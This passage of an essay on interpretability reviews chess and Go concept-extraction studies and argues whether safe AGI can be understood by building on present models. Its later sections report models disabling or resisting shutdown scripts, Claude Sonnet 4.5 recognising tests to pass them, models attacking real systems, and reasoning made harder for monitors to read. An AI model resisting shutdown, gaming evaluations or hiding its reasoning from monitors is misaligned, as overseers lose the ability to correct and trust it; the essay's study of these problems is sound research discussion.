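Their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, since the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for any set of whole-number changes that fits these results. Even with the larger figure, the gain is unlikely to be pure chance.

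The gain could also have come from the new puzzles being easier, or from the grandmasters simply learning to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped to rule out these explanations. Schut and colleagues made such a comparison with the student networks, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This allowed a queen sacrifice for a long-term advantage. Chess players already knew each of these ideas but were not used to combining them this way. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what this position has in common with another example of the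 same concept.

The researchers used AlphaZero's internals to choose which positions to show the grandmasters, who saw only positions and moves. The grandmasters learned to predict some of its moves without an explanation of how it finds them. This is a useful way to learn from a stronger player, but it falls well short of mechanistic understanding.

The approach seems to work beyond AlphaZero. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends it to Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source program, and reports new strategic concepts there too.

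### Are the deeper layers alien?

A study of another chess program seems to support the steeper part of Olah's curve. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without looking ahead through possible moves. They trained probes to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre. The probes were right up to about 85% of the time in early layers, but typically 50 to 65% of the time by layer 15 of 18, which is not much better than guessing. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers develop alien representations.

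The evidence is not enough to support that conclusion. The last layers select a move, and once that selection is nearly complete, a description of the position may no longer be necessary. The network could also still represent the concept in a form that these probes don't detect. In addition, this study compares layers within one network, whereas Olah's curve compares weaker networks with stronger ones.

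The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Their most accurate type of probe lost 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the concept. Either the network or the probes had partly relied on familiar arrangements of pieces. A concept that researchers find in ordinary games may therefore be less general than the human concept it is named after.

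Zhang (2026) came closer to measuring how much of a network people can describe. He broke the activity of a transformer that predicts legal moves in a small version of Othello into features, and checked whether combinations of simple facts about the board could predict when each feature was active. In the first layer, 58.1% of the features passed a test that allowed almost no false alarms or misses. A longer list of facts or a slightly looser test might cover many of the other 41.9%, so they aren't necessarily beyond human concepts. Still, this is a simple game with known rules, and a good list of human concepts didn't exactly describe many of the features even in the first layer.

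### Go and biology

In his review, Filan proposed go as a test of whether people can learn by looking inside a network. Players had already changed their views on corner openings after watching strong programs, and they used the programs' estimates of who was winning to review their own games. But as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about go by looking inside the networks. People did not even know whether the programs had learned the mathematics of the late endgame, the one part of go with a satisfactory theory.

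Researchers have since looked inside several go networks, mostly for things that players already knew. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used 10,000 games with written commentary to look for the terms that players use. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) studied how the program Leela Zero reads ladders, a pattern beginners learn early, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board. These studies can show how a network represents human knowledge, but they were not designed to add to that knowledge.

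Husna and Müller (2025) compared the moves of KataGo, a strong open-source program, with perfect play on endgame puzzles. This tests whether the program gets the right answer, which it could do without using the mathematical theory. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) is the project closest to what Filan wanted. It set out to explain a network's play so that people could learn from it, and some of its authors were go players. The evidence from chess is still clearer, because Schut and colleagues measured what players could do before and after.

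Features found in models of genomes and proteins can be checked against large databases of what biologists already know, whereas the final check on a chess concept was against AlphaZero itself. If a feature is active on a known part of many proteins, researchers can label it with some confidence. If it is also active on a protein for which nobody has recorded that part, the protein may have the part too, which a laboratory experiment could confirm.

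Databases help less with features that match nothing in them. Such a feature could be a discovery, but it could also be an accident of the training data or of the method that separated the features. Each one might need its own experiment, which can take far longer than a chess puzzle. In biology, the effort of interpreting features could therefore rise steeply once researchers have labelled the familiar ones, even if the unfamiliar ones turn out to be simple.

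### The concepts nobody extracted

The chess results fit a gentle rise in the effort needed to understand a system, at least just beyond what people already know. AlphaZero shares many concepts with people, and a dozen or so worked examples seem to have helped top players with some of the others. The probes that failed in deep layers and the difficulty of putting AlphaZero's concepts into words fit a steeper rise, though both have other explanations. None of these studies measured how quickly the effort rises. That would require comparing how long people take to learn from systems of increasing strength, but Schut and colleagues taught concepts from a single system in a fixed amount of time.

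People's success in learning selected concepts is also poor evidence of how hard the rest are to learn. Suppose a system has 1,000 concepts that people lack. People could learn 990 of them in a day each, but the other ten would take ten years each. Learning all 1,000 would take about 103 years, of which the easy 990 would take less than three. Researchers who keep only the concepts that a weaker network can learn would probably find mostly easy ones, and might think they had nearly finished.

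Even if players had learned all of 13 randomly chosen concepts, we couldn't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that they were unable to learn one in five of the system's concepts. The 13 were instead carefully selected, and the players improved on only 8. The researchers removed 97.6% of the candidates, but that figure doesn't measure the share players can't learn, since many of those removed may have been familiar ideas or patterns that applied to just one position. The search would also have missed any concept that the network doesn't represent as a single direction in its activity.

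This hardly matters to someone who wants to play better chess, since every new concept helps, but it matters a great deal to people who audit AI systems before release, as Olah and Filan both propose, because a concept they missed could be dangerous. A more informative experiment would draw features at random from a series of chess programs, ranging from weak to far stronger than any person. Researchers would record how many hours players needed to learn to predict when each feature was active, and count the features on which the players gave up.

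## Could safe AGI be understood by building on present-day research?

Whatever concepts an AGI uses, people would have a better chance of following them if the AGI grew out of systems they had already studied. The hopeful argument has four premises:

1. People can build AGI from parts like those of today's systems.
2. They can understand such parts well enough to tell a safe system from a dangerous one.
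3. Developers will keep to systems they understand that well.
4. Developers who do so will not fall far behind those who don't.

If all four are true, people could reach AGI without ever relying on a system they couldn't check. The argument requires only that there is one route to AGI on which systems stay readable, and that developers take it. It doesn't require every possible AGI to be readable, or today's findings to hold for all of them.

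### Why strong decay puts more weight on the first premise

Suppose that people can afford B years of a team's work on understanding an AGI, and go to it directly from systems they already understand. In the illustrative model used earlier, the most dissimilar system they can reach is at a distance of

d = ln(B / E₀) / k under strong decay

d = (B / E₀ − 1) / a under weak decay

If E₀ is one year and a and k are both 1, 20 years of work reaches 3 steps under strong decay and 19 under weak decay. Forty years reaches 3.7 steps under strong decay and 39 under weak decay, and 200 years reaches 5.3 and 199.

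If understanding decays only weakly as AI systems become less like those we have, a field that guessed wrong about the design of AGI could make up for it with more people and money. If the decay is strong, it mostly couldn't, and people could trust only an AGI close to systems they already understood. Studying intermediate systems lets researchers understand designs further from today's, but developers have to build those intermediate systems and give people time to study them.

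The first premise is also only that developers *can* build AGI from familiar parts. They might find a quicker way that uses unfamiliar ones. The argument then depends on the third premise to keep them from taking it and on the fourth to ensure that forgoing it doesn't set them back too much.

### Prosaic AGI

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, named the first premise in an essay on "prosaic AI alignment". He considered an AGI that people build by scaling up and combining existing techniques, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought researchers should work on making such a system safe even if they weren't confident that AGI would come this way. They could start at once because the techniques already existed, and AGI built this way might come soon. The term is still in use. Zvi Mowshowitz,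 in *Being Against Handoverism*, sums up a proposal by Boaz Barak of OpenAI as a plan to improve prosaic alignment and monitoring bit by bit and hope for the best.

Prosaic AGI looks much more likely now than it did in 2016. The models that prove famous conjectures are still large neural networks, and developers still pretrain them and then apply reinforcement learning. When Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety work in 2026, they came mainly from its pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference teams, as Business Standard's Barkha Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. (Inference means running a finished model.)

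Leading companies don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether techniques that work on open models would work on theirs, though testingthewaters thinks it fairly reasonable to expect that some would. The same post refers to looped transformers as if they were now normal. A looped transformer runs its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a word, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. If the strongest models work this way, they are still built from familiar parts, but their written reasoning may reveal less to anyone who monitors them by reading it. Outsiders may soon know even less about these models, since Anthropic plans to move more research into restricted computing clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets.

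*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a project that gives an idea of how much reinforcement learning changes a model. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared models before and after training for step-by-step reasoning. The two versions mostly made similar predictions about the next word. They differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model backtracks to correct itself. The original model could continue quite well from "Wait" but was bad at predicting when to write it. When the researchers had the original model write the text and used the trained one only to determine when to backtrack, they recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance.

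The training seems largely to have taught the model when to use abilities it already had, and much of what people knew about the original model could still apply. Longer reinforcement learning might also teach a model new abilities.

A system made from familiar parts can also be dangerous in unfamiliar ways. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents or deceive people, and that studying the risks of AI in them had felt like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology (reported in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Developers used recognisably similar methods to make the models that worry him now. The first premise can therefore be true of a system's parts even if people have little idea how the system will misbehave.

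### What interpretability teams now aim for

Two of the leading companies have moved their interpretability teams away from the strongest version of the second premise, that people can understand a network completely. In December 2025, the team that Neel Nanda leads at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. Progress had disappointed the researchers. Sparse autoencoders left persistent errors, and larger ones kept revealing concepts that smaller ones had missed. When researchers disabled one part of a network, other parts often compensated, so the experiment didn't show clearly what the disabled part had done. Models had also begun to work over many steps, with long written reasoning and outside tools, and most existing techniques worked poorly on this.

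The team now works on proxy tasks, which are tests on present models that stand in for a problem people expect with AGI, and tries the simplest methods first. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer that would shut it down partway through, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it to put shutdown first, it always complied. Another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after such an instruction.

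That investigation depended on the model writing out its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives the fact that models now do this less as one reason for a similar change of direction at Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading a model's reasoning was among the most useful methods of 2025, and it lost some of its value within about a year. This is a clear case of transfer decay in a method, without any obvious break in how developers build models.

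Lindsey's team used to put most of its effort into complete accounts of how networks work. It now favours research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of past incidents. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text work well enough for Anthropic to use monitors based on them, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. So according to people who build these tools, the second premise is not yet true.

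Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models, so Gao wants knowledge that applies beyond them. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of seeing which changes would break it than someone who has only seen it work. Gao compares relying on a method without understanding why it works to fixing software by switching settings at random until the fault disappears.

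His evidence of progress comes from the weight-sparse transformers described earlier. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of an ordinary language model with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total. In the sparse models, circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one in a day. But a neuron picked at random from these models is much less readable than those in the circuits, and the approach can't produce models as capable as the best ones. Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests that Gao's group can devise.

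Gao disagrees with Nanda's team about the first premise as well as the second. The team expects that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will be fairly similar to current language models. It doubts that researchers can learn much about those systems from small or artificial models, and says that studying a model unlike future systems mostly teaches researchers which methods work. Gao expects larger changes and looks for principles in small models. A critic who replied to him thought complete understanding was unattainable, but agreed that many of the ambitious projects were more likely to carry over to very different systems.

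Even specialists find it hard to predict which research topics will last. Google DeepMind's researchers suggested superposition as a sensible topic for anyone who expected AGI to differ from current systems, because it had stayed relevant for years and across architectures. Less than a year later, Cammarata argued that the best-known evidence for it had been misread.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that AI safety does not require mechanistic understanding. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he wrote that he had doubted the approach for years, which is why he left interpretability out of his list of unsolved problems in AI safety. He prefers to work from the top down, finding large patterns of activity associated with properties such as honesty, then monitoring or adjusting them. People forecast the weather similarly, without following every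 molecule of air. But a forecaster can check each forecast the next day, while nobody can check in the same way whether a monitor would catch a kind of deception that no system has yet attempted.

### Understanding everything and understanding enough

The second premise requires only enough understanding to tell safe systems from dangerous ones. Gao's critic doubted that this reduces the detail a person must understand as much as it seems to. A person can't hold all the detail of a large network in mind, and answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because being certain of any one answer requires knowing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network would overturn it.

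Finding a danger is much easier than ruling one out, as a case from 2025 shows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's standard tests, an unexpected drop from earlier models. It had become good at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team used a single pair of prompts to find a direction in the model's activity that correlated with suspecting a test. When they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The team knew very little about how the model recognised tests, and their simple method worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years.

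That was enough reason not to trust the 0%, but it could not show that 8% was the true rate. The direction might itself have contained something that caused misbehaviour, though Google DeepMind's researchers doubt this. If the rate had stayed at 0%, the result would have been much harder to interpret, since the model might have been safe or the team might have subtracted the wrong thing.

A rough calculation shows what partial understanding can and can't do. Nanda thought that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a real help alongside other techniques, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025. Suppose that a dangerous plan depends on one concept, that the model uses it on n occasions, and that each occasion is independent. The chance of catching it at least once is

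0.9 × (1 − 0.1ⁿ)

This is 81% for one occasion and 89% for two, and it never passes 90%. Monitoring more occasions makes up for the ones the tool misses, but not for the concepts it can't detect. The dangerous concept could also be more likely than average to be one the tool can't detect. A commenter on Gao's post pointed out that when developers use a monitor's readings to correct a model, they create an incentive for it to hide what the monitor looks for.

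People can sometimes rule out a particular danger without interpreting the network's internals. For example, a transformer's architecture limits how much it can reason in one forward pass, whatever its neurons represent. But a developer can loosen this limit by looping the layers, and then people would have to look for hidden planning directly.

Filan imagined tools that would give one of three results for a system: "OK", "dangerous" or "don't know". How useful they are depends on how often they return "don't know". As systems grew less familiar, good tools would return "don't know" more often, and tools that kept returning "OK" would be worse than having no tools.

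### Will developers wait?

Filan's assumption that developers will hold back dangerous systems covers only cases where checking is easy. He didn't assume that they would hold back a system if the check was inconclusive, or wait two years for a check to finish. Inconclusive checks and slow checks both seem likely if decay is strong.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) comes close to stating the second and third premises as company policy. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will, or must, hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Barkha Mathur reports that before the company adopts a significant new training algorithm, it also assesses whether people could still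 monitor a model trained that way. This practice could matter more than the delay because it could stop a company from choosing an unreadable design. By the time of release, the company has already paid for the system and has strong reasons to use it.

Other evidence is less encouraging, because none of the safety measures described here requires a developer to have a mechanistic account of a model before using it. The third version of Anthropic's safety policy drops Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about the risks, according to a critic quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and six companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence that month. But the accord is voluntary and one page long, and Vishal Mathur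 doubts that the companies will do as they say (*AI's familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn't for everyone*, 2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the six-week delay, because nobody else saw the original date.

In the discussion of Filan's post, Shah suggested a law banning systems above a certain amount of computing power unless their developers understood them mechanistically. Interpretability research would then make the law cheaper to obey and so easier to pass. Filan was doubtful, although he had more faith in interpretability than Shah did. He thought that if understanding barely worked or was very expensive, other laws against dangerous AI would look better, and that small improvements in interpretability would make no difference until they passed some threshold. If understanding decays strongly, each new kind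 of system would make that threshold harder to reach.

A developer who waits until release to check a model may check it too late. Filan wanted the check to come before a system could do serious harm, and for simplicity he treated that moment as the end of training. But models now act on real computers while companies are still testing them, and Lindsey's team has had to investigate cases in which models attacked real people and systems.

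### How far behind is too far?

Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. These gaps roughly limit how long a careful developer can spend trying to understand its models before others pass it.

Suppose a company leads by four months and everyone needs six months to build a new model. If the company studies each model for three months before starting the next, it is one month ahead after the first model, two months behind after the second and eight months behind after the fourth. If it can study each model while building the next, it keeps its lead as long as the study takes no more than six months, but it has to design each model before it understands the previous one. In the earlier example of strong decay, a team needed 2.7 years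 to understand a system one step away, and no company's lead would last that long.

A company loses less by waiting if its competitors have to wait too. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to build the next one, and wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Researchers could do a lot of useful testing in three months, but with present methods they are very unlikely to produce a full account of a new model in that time. A longer wait would use up much of the American lead over Chinese developers unless China agreed to a similar one.

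A network designed to be readable would take less time to understand. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* expresses confidence that people can engineer the most advanced systems to be understandable, though the company's business depends on this. In 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers saw no sign that such designs would become cheap enough to use for the best models.

### Laptops that people built and laptops that fell from the sky

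Shah originally brought up laptops to show how hard mechanistic understanding is. He had studied a lot of computer science and still couldn't explain mechanistically how a laptop works. He said he would be shocked if any single person could explain how one loads a website, down to the individual logic gates. Yet engineers design laptops for other people to understand, and good teaching materials exist, neither of which is true of neural networks.

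Filan replied that no single person has to understand the whole system. Different engineers understand different subsystems, others understand how the subsystems combine, and those working at the higher level can treat hardware faults as a small random error rate. By this standard, laptop makers understand their laptops, and AI developers might understand a network in the same way.

Engineers came to understand laptops by developing them over years, whereas a network that developers train all at once is like the laptop that fell out of the sky. Shah objected that building networks one module at a time would make them less competitive. The history of AI supports him, since general methods with more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems that relied on hand-designed structure. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called this the "bitter lesson".

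As a compromise, Shah suggested training each system all at once but reusing its modules in the next system once people understood them. If this worked, much of each new system would already be familiar, and people would have less left to understand.

Reusing modules might save less work than it appears to, because people also have to understand how the modules interact. Imagine a new system with 100 modules, 80 of which come from its predecessor. People have only 20 new modules to study, which saves 80% of the work of studying modules individually. But 100 modules form 4,950 pairs, and 1,790 of those include at least one new module, so the saving on pairs is 64%. Old modules might also behave differently when they receive new kinds of input. In practice, developers would probably let training adjust the old modules too, since freezing them would reduce performance, and people would then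 have to check whether their explanations of those modules still held.

Shah had raised a related worry that any description of a network in terms of modules leaves something out, and the problem can lie in what is left out. Programmers understand the code they write, and it still has bugs. Filan answered that once people have a description under which a module would be safe, they can retrain the module to fit the description better. He hoped that if they retrained each module separately, the remaining errors would be unrelated and would make the system perform a little worse rather than fail disastrously. This is a good answer for accidental errors, but it is weaker if the errors have a common cause, such as a blind spot in the tools used to describe every module.

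Developers might get some of the benefit by using what they know about a model to influence its training. Google DeepMind's researchers describe a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang in which every training example contained a misleading cue and nobody could change the examples. Casademunt and Juang found the part of the model's activity that corresponded to the unwanted concept and blocked it during training, so the model learned the task without the cue. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* proposes using interpretability to steer training more generally. This approach doesn't require building a system from modules, so it should reduce performance much less. But it improves a system only in a few known respects, and the rest remains as unfamiliar as before.

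Gao's plan also goes step by step, but it begins with much weaker systems. He thinks researchers could build a fully readable equivalent of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, and learn from it how to build a readable GPT-2. Nobody would use these models for anything but research, so competition would not be a problem until the readable series had to catch up with models many years ahead.

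### Problems that appear suddenly

Filan rejects the plan of scaling up slowly and fixing problems as they appear because problems might grow abruptly. That concern also bears on the middle course. However small the steps, at some point people will use a system of a given power in some field for the first time, and it may cause problems that there was no sign of in the previous system. The danger is greater if power increases in a jump.

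Sonnet 4.5 is a small example. Researchers had predicted for years that models would behave differently when they recognised a test, but Google DeepMind's researchers say that nobody had observed this before 2025, except in minor cases where a model remarked that it seemed to be in a test. The effect then became strong enough to invalidate a company's safety tests. Someone following the plan that Filan rejected would have seen the rate of misbehaviour fall to zero and scaled up.

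The middle course is less exposed to this, because people look inside each system as well as watching what it does. An abrupt change in behaviour can come from a gradual change in the internals, and people who followed the internals might see it coming. A dangerous ability might also need two modules to work together, one from the old system and one new. People would then know that the new module needed attention, and they could test the combination before giving the system real power.

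Researchers would still need to know what to test for. Lindsey's team could find the right direction with one pair of prompts because people already had the idea that a model might recognise tests. Filan wanted a theory of agents so that researchers would know which problems to look for before a system had them. Modules from an earlier system offer little help with a problem that nobody has thought of, because people judged those modules safe without considering it.
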